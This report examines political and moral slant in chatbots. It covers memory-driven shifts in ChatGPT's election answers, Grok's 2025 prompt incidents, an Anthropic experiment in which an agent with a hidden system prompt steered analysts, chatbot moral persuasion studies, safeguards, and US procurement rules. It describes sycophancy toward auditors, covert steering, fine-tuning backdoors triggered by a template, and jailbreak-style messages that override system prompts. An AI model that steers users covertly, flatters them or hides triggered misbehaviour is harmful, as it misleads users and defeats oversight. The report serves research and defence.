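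ChatGPT's memory uses a user's earlier conversations to tailor later replies, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. Users can also write custom instructions, and ChatGPT retains their opinions and preferences through both features (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025). Someone who once mentioned their job might therefore get a different answer about how to vote.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports a test of this by Princeton researchers in the last days before the November 2026 US midterms. They recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent election questions through their own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions were about where candidates stood, how the tariffs had affected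 the country, whom to vote for and what had happened at local campaign events.

Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw all four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing each answer's memory condition.

The memory effect is the average gap between answers given with memory and answers given without it, minus the average gap between answers from the same setting. Suppose the two answers with memory score −1 and −0.5, and the two without it score 0 and 0.5. The four mixed pairs differ by 1.0 on average and the two same-setting pairs by 0.5, so the memory effect is 0.5. The subtraction removes the ordinary variation between replies, which made the reading experiments by Geng and colleagues harder to interpret.

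The measured effect was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, equivalent to one answer in ten moving by one point. Memory also moved answers towards the participant's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average (p < 0.05).

The second result is more informative, although the statistical evidence for it is weaker. According to the project's summary, the baseline for the first result is the gap between two answers given without memory. A comparison with that baseline would show an effect even if memory only made ChatGPT's answers more variable, without favouring either side. Extra variability wouldn't systematically favour the user's own party, so it wouldn't explain the second result.

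The project's published examples show much larger differences between answers with and without memory than the average. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory and −3 with it, and the second answer recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Both came with memory on, but if half the answers used memory and it made no difference, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

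The slant seems to come mostly from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources, though answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026). The slant changed most on questions about news.

The same person asked the same question in the same account, so the researchers can attribute the shift to the memory setting rather than to differences between users, but they can't tell which memories were responsible. Participants weren't randomly assigned to a party, so a shift towards a user's own side could come from their job, their town or their earlier questions, without ChatGPT inferring how they vote. With memory off, models often still have access to a user's name, approximate location and usage data, so the audit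 may miss part of the personalisation. The judges may also have recognised some personalised answers by references to the user's life, although participants could hide such details before sharing the text.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gives an agent a single short memory to separate the effects of different memories. The memory is a fact about the user, such as that they identify as a Republican, work as a college professor or distrust the mainstream media, and the agent gets no instruction about how to use it. One memory, that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, is a placebo. If it changed the answers as much as the user's party did, the content of the memory would hardly matter. However, one sentence is a poor substitute for what ChatGPT has gathered from months of real conversations.

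The Princeton results are preliminary and concern ChatGPT's answers, not the participants' votes. Even a small slant could matter if enough people see it, but survey estimates of the share of US adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on the question's wording.

### Default leanings and why audits disagree

Memory shifts an answer from wherever the chatbot starts, and audits of that starting point don't agree with each other.

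Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models before Sweden's 2026 election. The models wrote just over 148,000 texts on 107 political issues, about three for each combination of model, issue and task. The 77 tasks included writing analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal it discussed and compared the results with the parties' positions. Most models were near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender.

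*ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reports on another analysis, from June 2026, with less uniform results. It found that six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, handled political questions in very different ways, and that some had a clearer partisan slant than others.

Both audits could be right. A model may write a balanced analysis when asked for one and take a side when asked a direct question. The audits may also define the political center differently, since a centrist position in Sweden could count as left-wing in the United States. A model that sides with the left on some issues and the right on others can also appear centrist when a study compares it with whole parties, even if few of its texts are neutral.

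The wording of the request can matter even more. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report on the design studio Convovo's test of nearly 500 midterm races. The prompt asked whom to vote for and told the model to name one candidate without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. GPT-6.1 Sol even picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

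OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton audit partly supports this, since ChatGPT recommended a candidate in fewer than one in 200 answers. But participants in the audit could get an answer that covered both candidates, while Convovo's prompt ruled that out. Convovo's test therefore shows which way the model leans when it has to pick a candidate, though the audit shows that it seldom picks one otherwise.

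A model may also adapt its answers to whoever seems to be running the audit. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) repeated three standard political tests on six leading models, then varied the identity of the person asking. With the usual prompt, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 75 to 82% of the 293 most partisan Pew questions. If a model infers from a bare survey question that an academic is asking, some of that lean may come from adapting to the academic. Users who come across the same way would still get that lean, but it wouldn't be a fixed property of the model.

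### Grok in May and July 2025

Auditors compare many answers under known conditions, but when a company changes its chatbot's instructions without telling anyone, outsiders usually have only screenshots and the company's explanation.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, which xAI runs as a reply bot on the social network X, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. The Guardian reported that when users asked why, Grok replied that its creators had instructed it to address the topic. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI reversed the change, and the replies stopped. The company didn't name the person responsible or release the exact wording of the change,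 but it began publishing Grok's system prompts.

In early July, The Verge reported that Grok's published prompt had a new line instructing it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line, deleted posts and temporarily stopped the bot from replying in text.

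Many observers blamed the new line, but xAI said on 12 July that an update to code outside the language model had restored old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, tests with and without particular lines showed that these instructions were responsible, because they led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones. The company then removed the old code.

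There is fairly good evidence that a prompt caused the May replies. They began soon after the reported change and stopped after its reversal, and the topic was so specific that a coincidence is hard to believe. The cause in July is less clear because the published line and the old instructions were active at about the same time. The model itself may also have changed, since Elon Musk had announced days earlier that Grok had improved significantly, and some users were trying to provoke the bot. xAI made several fixes at once, so we can't tell from the better-looking replies after 8 July which of them worked.

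xAI's tests are the right kind of evidence, but the company didn't publish the prompts it compared or how often each version produced extremist replies. It also had an interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of its model. News reports can't supply the missing numbers, because journalists and users share the worst replies and ignore the ordinary ones. Without a count of all replies before, during and after the change, there is no baseline and therefore no measurable shift.

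Still, xAI's account is plausible. None of the prompt lines it blamed mentioned Hitler or Jews, but broad instructions also produced content that nobody had requested in the laboratory experiments with roles and demonstrations.

### Analysts and an agent with a hidden lean

An operator can influence people through an inoffensive chatbot. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a paper Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested an agent that stayed honest and polite but favoured one option.

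Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, which estimates what effect something had, spent about an hour with Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. They had to work out whether an advisory programme had helped a fictional cooperative's farms, then recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four analytical decisions with two defensible options each, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

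In the experiment described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a random draw determined, without the participants' knowledge, which option the agent would favour in each decision, including the final recommendation. A hidden system prompt instructed the agent to argue for that option. The agent was also instructed not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

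They went with the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers had registered four estimates:

| What the agent's lean might change | Effect (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option participants chose in the four analytical decisions | +72 | < 0.001 |
| Whether they recommended expanding or ending the programme | +17 | 0.069 |
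| Whether their recommendation contradicted their own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | +53 | < 0.001 |

The 72 points and the 86% describe the same result. If participants choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% of the time when the agent favours the other, the difference is 72 points. The same figures would also result if the agent's lean determined 72% of the decisions and participants matched it by chance in half of the remaining 28%.

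The direct effect on the final recommendation could be due to chance. But the way the agent leaned on the earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. With 50 participants, that is a difference of about ten people, and the analysis was exploratory. The link is plausible, though, because the choice of measure affects how successful the programme looks. An analyst could make the final recommendation independently and still be relying on results that the agent had shaped.

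When the participants explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. None of the participants suspected that someone had assigned the agent its position.

This needn't mean that the agent overrode their judgement. It stated its view first in 77% of the decisions, and in 39% the participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Many probably had no opinion yet, and accepting a reasonable suggestion isn't a mistake when both options are defensible. The evidence of influence is stronger for participants who had already taken a side. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched 60% of the time, presumably 53 points more often than when it agreed.

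Because the agent's lean was drawn at random, the claim about its causal effect is unusually secure, even though the researchers registered their plan only after 17 people had started. The study had no group whose agent presented both options evenly and no group that worked without an agent, so it can't show how much more people defer to an advocate than to an ordinary assistant. An ordinary agent isn't neutral either, since without an assigned lean it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Many users could therefore be getting the same nudge without anyone intending it.

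The participants were also new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of experience as analysts. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, calls the crop-measurement task fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suspects that people are easier to influence on things that matter less to them. The same analysts might therefore be harder to influence on a moral question such as euthanasia.

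### Moral dilemmas with a chatbot

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* used two GPT-4o chatbots, one that argued from deontological principles and one that argued from utilitarian principles.

The researchers measured people's own inclinations with 20 dilemmas, each about whether to accept a harmful act. In ten of them, called incongruent, the harm brings a greater benefit, so the two theories disagree. In the other ten, called congruent, the benefit is too small, and both theories reject the harm. A method called process dissociation turns the answers into two scores:

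U = P(reject | congruent) − P(reject | incongruent)

D = P(reject | incongruent) / (1 − U)

U measures utilitarian inclination and D measures deontological inclination. Someone who rejects the harm in nine of the congruent dilemmas and four of the incongruent ones has a U of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a D of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Scoring the two separately can show that a person cares strongly about both rules and results. If someone's answers are perfectly utilitarian, U is 1 and calculating D would require dividing by zero, so the researchers had to exclude five such people.

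In the first study, participants answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with one of the two chatbots, usually in two or three exchanges, and then answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again. Of 160 recruits, 34 dropped out, and the final sample was 124. The second study had 274 participants and included a control group that never spoke to a chatbot, but it had no follow-up.

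The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. In the first two rows, a positive number means people leaned further towards their own chatbot's principles than the other group did.

| Comparison | Deontological inclination | Utilitarian inclination |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological and utilitarian chatbot groups, straight afterwards | 0.90 | 0.98 |
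| The same groups two weeks later | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Deontological chatbot minus no chatbot (second study) | +0.77 | −0.75 |
| Utilitarian chatbot minus no chatbot (second study) | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

These are large effects for a single session, but the gap in deontological inclination shrank by about 40% in two weeks, which is more than the "only slight decay" the paper describes. Relative to their own starting points, people kept 72% of the gain from the deontological chatbot and 81% of the gain from the utilitarian one. Only the deontological decline was statistically significant, and the researchers infer from this that utilitarian shifts last longer. But the two declines were similar in size (0.23 and 0.16 on the paper's scale), and the main analysis doesn't test whether they differ.

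A more serious limitation is that the chatbots discussed the same 20 dilemmas used to measure the effect. The immediate shift may partly reflect participants deferring to the chatbot on questions they had just discussed. Two weeks later, they may have remembered some of their answers, or an argument about a particular case, without changing their general outlook. The researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit this, but new dilemmas at the follow-up would have been a better test.

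The second study did include a test on new material. Participants rated their agreement with 11 proposed policies on a seven-point scale and said how likely they were to vote for each. The paper estimates that the deontological chatbot, by strengthening deontological inclination, lowered voting intentions for all 11 and agreement with 10. Agreement fell by an estimated 0.52 points for abortion freedom and 0.22 for legal euthanasia. It also fell for torture of terrorists and for limits on gun ownership, so the shift wasn't consistently to the left or right. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy.

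These estimates are less secure than the shifts in the table. The researchers randomly assigned people's chatbots but not their moral inclinations, so something else about the deontological participants could explain part of the link between their inclinations and their views on policy. The researchers attribute the result to a preference for leaving things as they are, since supporting a new policy means taking responsibility for it. If they are right, people who had talked to the deontological chatbot should also resist *repealing* existing policies of this kind, but the study only asked about new proposals.

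## Safeguards for deployed models

A user's remark, a hidden instruction, a stored memory or a slanted training set can shift a model's opinions, and no single safeguard covers all of these. Some measures reveal a shift before release, some reduce it, and others only help people trace it afterwards.

### Testing with opposite pushes

Most tests of moral bias ask the model questions without any added cues. Blandfort and colleagues recommend adding a matched pair of opposite cues to every such test as standard practice, and they have released their software for this. Adapting it to another benchmark mainly involves choosing two options and wording the cues. However, testing seven cues in two directions plus a baseline requires 15 sets of answers instead of one, though a developer could start with one or two cues.

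The extra answers are useful because a model's uncued score predicts little about how it responds to cues. Across 1,498 conditions, the strength of a model's uncued preference explained only about 16% of the variation in how unevenly it responded to opposite cues. On BBQ and DailyDilemmas, models with stronger preferences tended to be easier to push away from those preferences, while on triage they tended to be easier to push further in the same direction. A developer who has corrected one bias with a line in the system prompt therefore can't assume that a similar line will correct another.

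The test should also resemble real use. A test of a hospital's chatbot, for example, would use the hospital's actual system prompt, a typical patient's message and perhaps a pasted leaflet, followed by matched sentences for and against telling the patient the truth. Even a realistic test can only detect shifts on the subjects its designers thought to include.

### Previewing a fine-tune

A few-shot preview before fine-tuning takes very little compute, but it can miss large effects, as it did with the right-leaning economics answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* also tested presenting the examples as earlier turns of a conversation and using answers written by the fine-tuned model. Every version fell short of fine-tuning's effect by a similar margin.

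One likely reason is that a prompt leaves the model's safety training in place, while fine-tuning changes the weights that encode it. The gap was largest for the kind of output that safety training normally suppresses. The small number of examples in the preview probably contributes too.

The belief-dynamics formula shows how a small sample can mislead. Suppose a model's prior odds of giving a slanted answer are 1 to 9,999, and N examples again add 1.5 × √N to the log-odds. The model gives the slanted answer 0.3% of the time after five examples and 99.7% of the time after a hundred. The first five examples move the log-odds more than a third of the way to even odds, but the model's answers barely change. Although fine-tuning differs from adding examples to a prompt, a preview with several different numbers of examples would at least show whether the model was approaching the range where its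 answers change quickly.

The developer still has to test the fine-tuned model itself, ideally beside a copy trained on neutral material. In one test with 85 prompts meant to draw out extreme right-wing views, a model judge scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09, while the versions trained on right-leaning economics and on balanced economics both scored 0.28. Without the balanced copy, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of the slant.

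Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the side effects of fine-tuning. All but one of the fine-tuned models scored within a point of the original on a school mathematics benchmark. Some side effects were also far from the subject of the training data, so a company tuning a finance chatbot, for example, would be unlikely to think of testing for them. On 40 prompts in which users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, the original model scored 0.74 for pushing back. A version trained on right-leaning answers to practical finance questions scored 0.51, and one trained on marketing copy for food supplements scored 0.59. These figures are rough because they come from so few prompts.

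### Telling a model to judge independently

An operator could also add an instruction to evaluate each question independently of outside consensus. Kim and Flanigan tested this in their nine-model study of endorsements. The table shows how often models changed their answers to moral questions after a strong note endorsed the other option. A change is "harmful" if the model abandons the benchmark's answer and "helpful" if the model adopts it.

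| Model | Harmful: no instruction | Harmful: instruction | Helpful: no instruction | Helpful: instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 3.6% | 15.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.2% | 16.0% | 62.4% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.4% | 0.9% | 12.4% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 36.0% | 29.1% | 39.7% | 32.7% |
| Average of all nine | 37.1% | 16.3% | 36.8% | 17.2% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that the instruction makes models less compliant without making them more discerning. The first claim is well supported. The instruction cut the average rate of change by more than half, although the reduction ranged from nearly total in Llama 3.1 70B to about a fifth in Qwen3 32B. The second claim depends on the benchmark's moral labels, which matched the models' answers no better than chance. With such labels, "harmful" and "helpful" changes would fall together even if the instruction had made the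 models more discerning.

On factual questions, where the labels are more reliable, the ratio of helpful to harmful changes rose from 1.59 to 1.95. This ratio can rise even when a model becomes worse at accepting corrections, so the increase does not by itself show better judgement. Suppose that when users dispute its answers, a model abandons 30% of the correct ones and corrects 40% of the wrong ones. If an instruction lowers these rates to 10% and 20%, the ratio rises from 1.3 to 2, but the model accepts half as many corrections.

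Whether the instruction improves accuracy depends on how often the model is right before the user objects. If 80 of its 100 answers are correct and the user disputes all 100, it ends up with 64 correct answers without the instruction and 76 with it. If only 30 are correct at first, it ends up with 49 without the instruction and 41 with it. A test of such an instruction should report the model's initial accuracy and, separately, how often it keeps correct answers under pressure and how often it corrects wrong ones.

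The notes in this study contained no reasons, so it is unclear whether the instruction would also make models ignore good arguments. This matters especially for ethical judgements, because a new fact about a case can justify changing the verdict. Kim and Flanigan suggest training models on pairs of cases where the model should accept a social cue in one and reject the same kind of cue in the other.

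How well a system prompt instruction works also depends on how reliably the model follows system prompts. Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested models on conflicting system and user instructions. User messages written in the style of a jailbreak reduced the two Llama models' compliance with the system prompt to 2% or less, but caused no similar collapse in Gemma 4 31B. Wording the system prompt more authoritatively raised compliance by 27 points in gpt-oss-20b but barely raised it in Llama 3.1 8B. These conflicts were over format and style, not opinions, but the results are reason enough for operators to retest a prompt-based safeguard whenever they switch models.

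### Filtering and diluting training data

Companies that offer fine-tuning can screen customers' data for harmful content. The economics datasets passed moderation because they contained nothing objectionable. One right-leaning answer, for example, recommends taxing consumption instead of capital, which is a respectable position. But all 200 answers lean the same way, and a filter that checks them one at a time can't detect that.

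A filter could instead score the political lean of every answer and flag a dataset whose average is one-sided. This would probably catch the economics answers, but it would be much less likely to catch the country fan's answers about music, which shifted the model's politics about as far even though they weren't about politics. It would also flag many legitimate datasets, such as a trade union's advice for its members.

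Another option is to dilute the slanted data. In the economics experiments, mixing in an equal number of generic answers about programming, productivity and everyday tasks removed only about half of the left-leaning shift. A larger share of generic data might work better, but the experiments tested only this ratio.

Dilution can also make a problem harder to find, as Dubiński and colleagues showed with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate was 25.0% when the system prompt contained the Python template. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 43.3%.

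Passing tests on ordinary questions is weak evidence that a model will behave well in rare contexts. Suppose one message in 1,000 contains a cue that makes a model give misaligned answers 22% of the time, and the model otherwise behaves perfectly. A tester who tries 1,000 typical messages has about an 80% chance of seeing no misaligned answers, but a service that handles a million messages a day would produce about 220 of them.

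Asking a larger number of typical questions is an inefficient way to find such a problem. It is better to rewrite standard questions to share a topic, format or system prompt with the doubtful part of the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did. This only works if the developer knows which part is doubtful, so it would not find a secret trigger phrase planted by an attacker. Dubiński and colleagues still consider dilution and similar remedies worthwhile, because these remedies often remove the bad behaviour from ordinary conversations and reduce it elsewhere.

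Their experiments measured harmful answers in general, not political slant. But a chatbot trained mostly on generic help and partly on slanted finance advice could plausibly develop the same split, giving even-handed answers in casual conversation and slanted ones once the user mentions investments.

### Prompts, logs and memory

After release, the simplest safeguard is to control who can edit the system prompt. The operator could require a second person to approve each change, to guard against the kind of unauthorised edit that xAI blamed for Grok's replies in May 2025. The operator could also run the same opposite-push audit on the old and new versions before switching.

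Publishing system prompts, as xAI then began to do, lets outsiders check them for slanted instructions. But by xAI's own account of the July incident, Grok's input also included text that was not in the published prompt. Publication works only if the operator publishes all the text it adds and someone can confirm that the published version is the one in use.

Useful logs record the model version and the complete prompt behind each reply, including memories and retrieved documents. An investigator can then rerun the prompt with one part removed and count how often the answer changes. The logs also contain users' private conversations, so a company has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

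Logs of a model's written reasoning can also help detect some failures. Kim and Flanigan sorted 500 reasoning traces in which a model had followed a misleading note. On factual questions, the reasoning reached the correct answer in about 35% of cases before the model gave the wrong one, a mismatch that an automated check could detect. In most of the remaining cases, the note had already influenced the reasoning, so the trace and the answer agreed. On moral questions, only 16% of traces showed a mismatch, though this figure depends on the same unreliable labels.

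Memory is a different problem because nobody at the company writes the text that causes the shift. Switching memory off for questions about voting would remove the shift that the Princeton audit found in ChatGPT's election answers and leave the feature available for everything else. However, a farmer who asks about the candidates would have to mention farming again to hear about agricultural policy. The average shift was small, so limiting memory on a few sensitive subjects seems more proportionate than limiting it generally.

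Finally, an operator that wants its chatbot to favour something can tell users so. None of the analysts in Anthropic's experiment suspected that someone had assigned the agent its position. A one-line notice would have informed them, but none of them received one, so the experiment can't show whether it would also have made them harder to influence.

### Federal purchasing rules in the United States

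The US government has made some of these measures conditions for selling to it. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) is an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

The order sets out two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires models to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's outputs unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

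That exception allows a good deal of steering. An official can ask for a conservative critique of a policy, for example. A hidden instruction to argue for one side, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, would break the rule. Vendors can meet the requirement to be transparent about such judgements by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, without releasing the model's weights. The word "intentionally" seems to exclude accidental slants, such as those from fine-tuning on one-sided finance advice, though the general demand for neutrality might still cover them.

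The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out such orders, issued detailed guidance in December 2025. The guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), tells agencies to request four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics, and details of any prompts or fine-tuning that a reseller has added. These optional items reveal the most about steering. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

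The guidance repeats the neutrality principle but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that it read more like the government's approach to high-risk contracts than the politically charged order. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation is a weakness because the result of a political test depends so much on its format that a vendor could try several formats and report the one in which its model looks most neutral.

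The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies, went further on testing but less far on neutrality. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of its draft contract clause, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The clause GSA then adopted drops most of that language (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

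The clause also lets the government suspend a model at any time and run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", which gives it a check on vendors' own results. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases the bias of a model's outputs. But a vendor that doesn't measure bias before and after each update will have nothing to report, and two measures of bias may give conflicting results about whether an update increased it.

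The Pentagon kept the original principles. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a memo of 20 October 2026 describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory and provides contract templates that Pentagon branches can adapt to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same model to several federal buyers may therefore face different neutrality wording in each contract.

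### Fixed neutrality or steerable models

The argument for fixed neutrality is strongest for public services. People who ask a government chatbot about benefits or voting didn't choose its political slant, usually can't read its system prompt and may have nowhere else to go. One model can also answer millions of people, so a slant too small for any of them to notice could still have a large combined effect.

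The main difficulty is defining neutrality. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and its coalition partners called the neutrality provision in the GSA's draft technically infeasible, poorly defined and open to political misuse. Brookings likewise questions what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" would mean in practice. The experiments support the complaint about definitions. Even economics answers written to be balanced moved GPT-4.1 to the right, and the political centre differs between countries. When neutrality is a condition of a government contract, the administration in office has a large say in what counts as neutral, and the next administration may change the definition.

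A narrower requirement would be symmetry, meaning that a model responds equally well to matching requests from opposite sides. Audits that push a model in opposite directions can measure this without locating a political centre. Symmetry suits a question like whether to admit more immigrants, but not one where one side's claim is false. A model that defended a true and a false statement about vaccines equally strongly would meet this requirement but violate the order's truth-seeking principle.

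The alternative is to let different communities adjust a model to their own values. Many ethical questions have no neutral answer. A Catholic hospital and a secular one may have good reasons to want different advice about end-of-life care, and a single compromise might suit neither. Campaign staff, clergy and novelists also need text that takes a side.

The people who set a model's values are often not the people who get its advice. For example, a patient at a Catholic hospital may not be Catholic. Steering can also produce a caricature of a community instead of its actual views, as it did with the simulated Korean citizens, and fine-tuning can slant a model's answers on subjects that the community never meant to change.

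The exception in the executive order is a reasonable compromise because it permits a slant only when users have asked for it or can readily see it. A perfect definition of neutrality then matters less, since people who know about a slant can take it into account or use another service. This protects users less where there is no other service, as with many government chatbots, so the default answers there need the most careful testing.
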